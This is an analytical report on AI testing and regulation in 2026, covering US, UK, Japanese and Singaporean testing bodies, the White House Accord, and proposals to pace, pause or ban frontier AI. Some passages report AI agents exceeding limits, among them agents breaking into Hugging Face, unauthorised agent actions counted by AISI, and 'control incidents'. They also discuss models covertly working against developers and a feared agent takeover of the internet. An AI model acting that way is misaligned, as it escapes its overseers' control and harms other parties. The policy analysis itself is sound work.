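In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, evaluates models for national security risks, chiefly hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The five companies did not include Meta.

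CAISI's position within the government is weak. No statute establishes it, so an administration could close or redirect it. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months, and the head of NIST has filled in since, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, far less than its British counterpart's.

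The US centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, adds an S to its acronym. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Head Topics adds that the centre has stopped publishing its regular safety assessments, and that critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. This is a poor arrangement for getting companies to trust the testers with their secrets and the public to trust the results.

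The centre still publishes guidance. On 16 October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident", the central term, occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and so compromises the limits its operator has set. An agent that broke into another company's servers during a test would meet this definition even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's law would often not cover it. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent, because the agent was then following someone's instructions. Under the practices, developers should expect their agents to find and exploit mistakes in the test environment, give them as little access as possible, and be able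 to stop them quickly.

### Thirty days for the defenders

After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House came close to adopting a stricter testing policy. CSIS records that Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, spoke of a process in which models are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". An early draft of the order Trump signed in June would have made government vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft gave the government 90 days with each model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump put off signing it after objections from industry and from his former AI adviser David Sacks. The final order is voluntary and allows the government up to 30 days.

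Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in widely used software, and plans to give a few banks and power companies access on 1 May. Under the order, the developer can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer may give federal agencies access from 1 April. Officials can then look for weaknesses in government systems and help the developer choose the first outside users. A new clearinghouse, set up by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, checks the flaws companies find and decides which patches are most urgent. The banks and power companies get the model on 1 May, and the public may get it later.

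The developer can decline at any stage. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The agencies therefore can't use it to postpone the May release, even if they think the model is dangerous.

This procedure gives defenders a head start, but it isn't designed to establish whether a model is safe. The test that decides which models are covered measures only hacking ability, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not be covered. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreement with the developer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that reviews under the order may build on CAISI's evaluations, so the two schemes may overlap.

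Outsiders can't easily assess the White House's framework for testing AI models, because its details are secret. The administration finalised them by early August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, revealed that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

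The Ethical Tech Project (2026), an American non-profit, wants the government to explain how it decides which models are covered, what happens when the review period runs out, who chooses the early users, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public will learn. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing early users or the names of the companies that took part.

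### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the federal government issued a compulsory export control directive that barred people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CSIS reports. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, but as CSIS describes this directive, it would also have shut out foreign engineers living in California.

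The episode shows the limits of the June order's ban on licensing, which applies only to the order's own section and leaves the government's other powers intact. The government used those powers to restrict two commercial models at short notice, without a new statute or a public standard for when a model is too dangerous to share.

By September the dispute had moved on to a newer model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released it only to a set of American organisations and said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to the Greek news site Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Foreign customers were therefore still waiting for Anthropic's strongest model three months after the directive. In July the White House had similarly demanded that OpenAI's new model go first to organisations the government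 had approved, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Politico*, an article based partly on Politico's reporting.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the text that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces. Each company promises four things:

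- controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

On paper, the Accord's outside check is more demanding than Illinois's annual audit. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company complied with its duties and its own framework, while an auditor under the Accord checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", although the company decides what is intended. The Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves.

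The promises now have deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first compliance review by their board committees by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder for them to learn whether the auditor found anything.

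OpenAI has gone further than the others are known to have gone. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November the company announced agreements with four outside evaluators, citing its commitments under the Accord. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. The evaluators may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This is deeper access than any of the three state laws requires, so voluntary agreements can give evaluators more access than a statute does. However, California sued OpenAI in the same week, and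 the company had spent months explaining what its agents had done at Hugging Face, so a developer under less pressure might offer less.

The Accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The administration's willingness to do so may depend on Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the task force will review the government's current mechanisms for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers.

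Clayton has already rejected a pause and argued that consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes his comparison with the early days of flight: "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." It's an odd comparison for someone who favours voluntary safeguards, because an American manufacturer can't put a new airliner into passenger service until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. Clayton's other example, investor protection, depends on disclosures that companies must make by law.

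### Overriding the states

The administration relies on voluntary agreements at the federal level and is trying to remove binding state rules. A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules, and an executive order that December created a task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026, CSIS reports, the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

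New York and Illinois copied most of California's frontier safety law, which weakens companies' otherwise fair complaint about having to satisfy fifty different statutes to release one model. What would replace those laws matters more. A federal statute that kept their duties and applied them nationally would lose little. A statute that overrode them and left the Accord in their place would replace the fines, and in California and Illinois the whistleblower protections too, with unenforceable promises.

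Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote in November 2026 that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and tests before release, but none had become law. For now the state laws apply alongside the federal agreements.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its institute, AISI, in 2023, and Business Standard calls it the best-funded government AI body in the world. Its staff test how well models can hack, help with chemical or biological work, and act on their own for long periods, and they try to break the safeguards that developers add. They usually do this before a model's release, using access that the developer grants voluntarily. AISI gives developers its findings privately, so they can fix problems in time, and publishes some results and research. It also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations,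 so a university or a foreign institute can reuse its methods.

AISI can't block a release because it isn't a regulator. No Act of Parliament gives it the right to see a model or order changes. If its testers got past a model's biology filter a week before launch, they could tell the developer and warn ministers, but the developer would decide what to do.

The governing Labour Party promised to change this in its 2024 manifesto, which proposed binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians from both Houses had backed a campaign for such rules by the pressure group ControlAI. A bill could give AISI a legal right to test, or give a separate regulator the power to act on what AISI finds. The second option might preserve more of the current trust between the companies' engineers and AISI's scientists, because the scientists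 still couldn't impose fines.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. An American official explained the request by saying that these are "American companies" and that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

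### Japan and Singapore

Japan put the voluntary approach into a statute. Its AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, creates a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and calls for a national plan. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance and advice. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the Act contains no fines. Officials with evidence that a product is unsafe therefore have to rely on persuasion and publicity, unless the product breaks another law.

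Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, has published two technical guides, one on what to evaluate and one on how to run red teaming. The first lists ten subjects, including toxic output, misinformation, privacy, security and robustness. Unlike China's standard, the guides set no pass mark, and a company doesn't have to follow them before launching a service.

Singapore has concentrated on giving companies the tools to test their own products. AI Verify, which the government introduced in 2022, combines software tests with a checklist of company processes. Companies run the tests and complete the checklist themselves, and can show customers the resulting report. Project Moonshot, a later toolkit, serves a similar purpose for products built on language models.

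In 2025 Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that standard tests of the underlying model revealed little about whether a particular product worked. Testers had to decide what could go wrong where each product would be used, and often had to create new test data. They also needed to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. These lessons are useful to a hospital or a bank, but they matter less for catastrophic misuse, which depends on what the underlying model can do for someone who ignores the intended product.

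### Testing together

Ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. They hoped to agree on testing methods so that one country's results would be meaningful in another. Several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the network's first joint exercise. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts that weren't in a text it had been given. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

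A second exercise, which Singapore helped to lead, tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and automated graders made enough mistakes that people had to check their work. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The testers learned to read the record of an agent's actions, because its success or failure at a task does not show whether it acted safely.

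The exercises improved testing methods, and their organisers didn't present them as verdicts on whether a model was safe to release. The first two used models with public weights, so the institutes avoided the hardest part of cooperation, which is getting permission from a developer or another government. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 in September suggests that sharing an unreleased American model would be far more difficult.

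### When a developer says no

Voluntary testing may fail in the cases that matter most, because a company that expects a bad result has the strongest reason not to take part. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic twice declined within a month to submit a model to AISI.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, answered this worry in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He said the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra before its release, and that its relationships "enable us to test a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". In other words, testers who see one leading model learn roughly what its rivals can do. That is reasonable for warning banks and hospitals about the next generation of hacking tools, but it works less well for judging how a particular model behaves. Of the 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents that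 AISI reported in August, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Kommersant. The count depends partly on how often the testers ran each model, but it is a reason to doubt that testing one developer's model shows how another's will behave.

Supporters can also point out that companies rarely withdraw. Developers get free work from skilled testers, some of whom know classified details of real attacks, and refusing would look bad. Anthropic's case is good evidence that cooperation can survive a serious dispute. The company renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while fighting the government in court, after the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk for refusing to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

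It may also be evidence that the company couldn't risk another one. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving officials a say in who gets early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. American officials can use contracts, export controls and the president's goodwill as leverage, so a developer's agreement with them isn't entirely voluntary. British officials have much less leverage, and a law would only partly help. Parliament could require companies to submit every model they sell in Britain for testing, but that wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't selling there.

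## Proposals to slow, pause or ban frontier development

American and British testers can warn a developer about a model, but they can't stop its release. In 2026 legislators, campaigners and AI companies proposed giving someone that power. The mildest proposal would let a judge suspend a single model, while the harshest would imprison people for up to 20 years for building one that is too capable.

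### Stopping one dangerous model

In October 2026, Anthropic representatives showed members of Congress a draft bill. According to Politico's reporting, carried by CNA, it would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophe.

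Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine each company and its models. If they found such a risk, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and the developer would presumably have to satisfy the same judge before resuming. The draft bars every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

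The word "imminent" greatly narrows this power. Even if evaluators showed that a model can guide a biology graduate through growing a dangerous virus, a judge could still ask who was about to do it and when. The European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model without going to court or showing that harm is imminent.

Companies could also pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, notes that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky mortgage-backed securities received top ratings. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that uses independent standards to test how products fail.

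An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* said the company's draft bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that it would override some state AI laws and leave the government unable to block dangerous models unless catastrophe was imminent, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

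In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed another bill, which would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A year later Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. The guidelines would be voluntary, as Common Dreams points out. Support for compulsory shutdown mechanisms, or "kill switches", may also be growing. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours slowing AI down, sees signs that large majorities in Congress might back them. State legislators dropped a similar requirement after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

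### Slowing the whole frontier

A court order against one model leaves its developer free to train the next one. Advocates of pacing want to control how fast models improve.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wanted to make sure that governments and companies could slow development later, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

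By September 2026, Amodei wanted to start pacing frontier development because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He worried that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

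His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams and the Greek technology site Infocom describe what they would involve:

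- companies assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as those of releasing it;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe;
- independent evaluators work inside each company;
- a much more capable new model may not help improve future ones for its first 60 to 90 days;
- the government can block training or deployment if a model's abilities pass set thresholds and safeguards haven't kept up.

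Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had followed the rules. This goes well beyond the bill Anthropic was promoting six weeks earlier, which protected training and internal use from every agency but one. Bullock praised the essay but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation. Anthropic could show he was wrong by publicly supporting a bill that contained the fifth principle.

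The waiting period is the most original of the five. When a company finishes training a model, it can immediately use thousands of copies to write code and run experiments for the next one. If the next model is better at this work, the one after it may arrive even sooner, leaving people less time to study each model before it is used to develop another. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He would let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially, as the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports.

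The length of the delay matters a lot. If a company finished training a model on 1 January 2027, Amodei's rule would let it start using the model to develop successors between 2 March and 1 April. Anthropic's own voluntary delay is 14 days, so its staff could start using the model this way on 15 January. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, thinks even Amodei's proposed legal minimum would let progress accelerate dramatically. That seems right if laboratories keep using older models to develop new ones during the delay, which the rule allows.

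### Dividing up the computers

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, has proposed stricter and more detailed limits. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four tentative options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models used only inside a company. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. The pause would end once officials had a workable way to let training resume.

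Under the second option, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would then have at most 5,000 left for everything else, including training its next model. A training run that takes three months on 50,000 chips would take 30 months on 5,000. The company could still earn money from its existing models, so the rule would hurt it less than a shutdown.

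Auditors would have trouble deciding which research counts as safety research, since a technique that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish nearly all the code and results from the 25% reserved for safety research. A company that secretly used this share to build a better product would then have to reveal its discoveries to competitors.

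The third option limits which models a company may use to automate AI research. The tentatively proposed rule allows only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, so the company could not use the model in the January example for this purpose until October.

The fourth is a legal limit on risk itself, judged by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues think this would be ideal if governments could do it well, because companies would gain an incentive to choose safer methods and could advance whenever they had good evidence of safety. They give the example of a limit of 1% a month on the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. A company that ran a constant 1% risk every month would accumulate

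1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11

or about 11% in a year. That is an alarming figure for a legal limit, although the 1% was only an illustration. A bigger problem is that nobody can measure such a risk to within one percentage point. The proposal's supporters concede that subjective assessments would leave it vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials.

### A limit on intelligence

On the day Amodei published his five principles, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Altman and Brockman want a limit on ability as well as proof of good behaviour, because even a system that faithfully pursued its developers' goals might leave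 people unable to understand or correct what it was doing. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text:

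perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position i. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give each correct token a probability of one third, for a perplexity of 3.

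Perplexity takes little compute to measure and, unlike an exam score, doesn't depend on how many attempts the testers allow. But companies could compare their scores only if they all used the same text, none had trained on it, and they adjusted for their different ways of splitting text into tokens. Nobody can tell from a perplexity of 3 whether a model can write malware. Further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, which is presumably one reason OpenAI wants to use other evaluations too.

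OpenAI would focus the first threshold on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" and said its details would matter a lot.

### Pausing until the world agrees

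In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in a bill text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The signatories could support this without agreeing on whether those conditions will ever be met. A law would need much more detail, for example on how many dissenting scientists are enough to prevent a consensus.

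The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has drafted an international agreement to implement a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would limit the compute used in training runs, ban research that brought superintelligence closer, and track AI chips to check compliance. People could keep using current AI systems. The halt would last until the coalition's members thought development could resume without the risk of catastrophe.

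In June 2026, Anthropic floated a similar but much vaguer idea, "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the company meant it.

In March 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the text quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Inspectors can see a building site much more easily than a training run. But laboratories could keep training models in their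 existing data centres, and a hospital that wanted new capacity to run existing models would have to wait.

### Banning superintelligence by statute

In September Sanders went further, announcing a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the two said that the companies were losing control of their systems. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

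The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI development. The pause would end when a new cabinet-level agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill also includes prison terms, which the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

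The scope of the proposed ban depends on the definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the day the sponsors announced the bill, and Brockman said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that can do most of what people can. Read literally, the summary's definition could cover a product already on sale. The press release uses a higher standard, systems that "surpass human intelligence", which might exclude Astra.

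The summary also covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". This describes the danger much better, but no agency could safely test for that ability directly, so it would have to be inferred from lesser ones, such as hacking or avoiding shutdown.

### Where testing becomes a pause

The proposals look less far apart when set out by what would start and end each halt:

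| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What halts | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | One model | Presumably, a further court order |
| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable new model | The law, with extensions by an agency | The model's work on its successors | 60 to 90 days, or longer |
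| Amodei's fifth principle | Abilities pass a threshold without matching safeguards | The government | Training or deployment | Better safeguards |
| OpenAI's thresholds | A model reaches the next capability threshold | Common standards among developers | Progress past the threshold | Proof of adequate safeguards |
| AI Futures' first option | A government order | The government | Improvement of frontier models | Rules under which training can resume |
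| MIRI's draft agreement | The agreement takes effect | The member states | Large training runs and some research | Agreement that development can be safe |
| Sanders–Casar pause | The bill becomes law | Congress | Advanced AI development | A working agency with rules and reviews |
| Sanders–Casar ban | A system meets the definition | The new agency | Superintelligence | Nothing |

A test becomes a conditional pause if officials can block a model that fails it, because the developer has to stop until the model passes. Amodei's fifth principle would produce an indefinite halt if the required safeguards never arrived, even though he rejects a general pause. Similarly, the pause proposed by Sanders and Casar would become a system of testing once their proposed agency had written its rules, because developers could then resume work on models below the level of superintelligence by passing a review.

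The two proposals still differ on who bears the burden of proof. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop work until a regulator is ready, and the developer would then have to show that work can resume. Anthropic's draft bill would let work continue unless the government persuades a judge to stop it. Because nobody understands these models very well, the side that bears the burden of proof will often lose.

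Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project reject case-by-case approval. In an essay described by Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a model will pose, so a review could give a reckless company a "stamp of approval". If they are right, this problem affects the reviews planned by Sanders and Casar as much as Amodei's. Only limits that don't require a judgement about each model, such as a cap on computing power, would avoid it.

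### The argument for restriction

Supporters of the stronger proposals differ on details, but most of them rely on an argument like this:

1. Developers are making models more capable faster than anyone is learning to test and control them.
2. If people lose control of a sufficiently capable model, they may be unable to repair the damage.
3. Some of the most dangerous steps happen inside the laboratory, before any test for release.
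4. Governments therefore need the power to stop training and internal use until safeguards have caught up.

The third premise has the firmest support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so even a perfect check at release would have come too late. A model can also help design its successor months before any customer uses it. The first premise has unusual backing, since Amodei and many others who build the models accept some version of it. Judging how far safeguards lag behind requires evidence about tests and security.

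The second premise is the most speculative. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the economic damage was small. Amodei's fear of a swarm that takes over the internet deserves attention because he knows the technology in detail, but it is a forecast and doesn't settle the matter. Advocates of restriction can answer that they don't need certainty, because waiting unnecessarily would only lose some time, while going ahead may be a mistake that society has no opportunity to correct.

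These premises support a halt that ends when safeguards are good enough. Justifying a permanent ban also requires believing that safeguards will never be good enough for superintelligence, or that people could never be confident that they were. Sanders and Casar give many examples of companies losing control of present systems, but these are better evidence for a pause than for a permanent ban.

### What a halt would cost

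Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons. He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the world would lose great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

His case for the benefits is partly personal. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a long halt would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Those losses would also be irreversible, which weakens the claim that a halt would only delay the benefits. But scientists could still use existing models during a pause on new training, so they would lose only what better models would add, which is much less than the whole benefit of AI.

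In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice if it can't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that every relevant country and company joined. This is a fair request, because an objection to pausing alone isn't an argument against a joint pause.

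Supporters of a full stop think pacing misunderstands the danger. Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just "ease up on the gas pedal". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Much of the dispute between pacing and a ban is about whether the danger is like this, close and impossible to see. If it comes gradually and gives warning, slowing down leaves time to react, and stopping may be unnecessary.

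### Would a rival simply continue?

President Trump's objection is again about China. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times also criticized Amodei's plan, calling it an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance.

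If a less careful country took the lead during a pause, the world might end up with the same dangerous systems and worse people in charge of them. This is a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but a much weaker one against a short delay for testing if the leading country is at least a few months ahead. Amodei wants to widen the American lead by blocking chip exports to China and protecting models from theft, partly so that American companies can go more slowly without falling behind.

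Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, and may steal weights and research, so they would have less to draw on if American laboratories slowed down. The effect would shrink as Chinese companies did more original work. Advocates of a ban generally accept that one country can't solve the problem alone. Sanders and Casar would make an international prohibition official American policy, and MIRI's draft begins with the United States and China. An international ban also raises the question of whether each country could check that the other had stopped.

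### Drawing the line

Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, objects that governments can't pause recursive self-improvement until they define it. He asks whether it would include using a coding agent to improve the software that trains a model, or letting an agent run experiments and select the best results. Anthropic already uses Claude to write more than 80% of the code it adds to its systems, so a pause based on a broad definition would prohibit much of the company's ordinary work. A pause based on a narrow definition might apply only when no human was involved, and a company could avoid it by having an employee press a button.

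The nine-month rule from Lifland and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty because a date is much easier to check than a degree of autonomy, although auditors would still need to see which models researchers had used, and for what. Lorica has a different doubt about proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model could do internal research. Customers who ask a model for recipes and spreadsheets won't reveal what it would do with access to a laboratory's training systems. Any waiting period has this weakness unless someone uses the time to run the right tests.

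### Who gains from the rules?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, thinks rules for frontier laboratories would let the largest ones write the regulations and shut out competitors who can't afford as many lawyers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but never considers how to make the officials who control the kill switch trustworthy.

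In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down.

A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and not every detail of this one favours Anthropic. The waiting period would apply to a model that advances the frontier, so it would restrain the leader while competitors caught up. Audits and embedded evaluators could favour Anthropic, because their cost matters less to a company with billions in revenue. The suspicion of self-interest is least plausible for a ban on superintelligence, since the leading laboratories have the most to lose from it.

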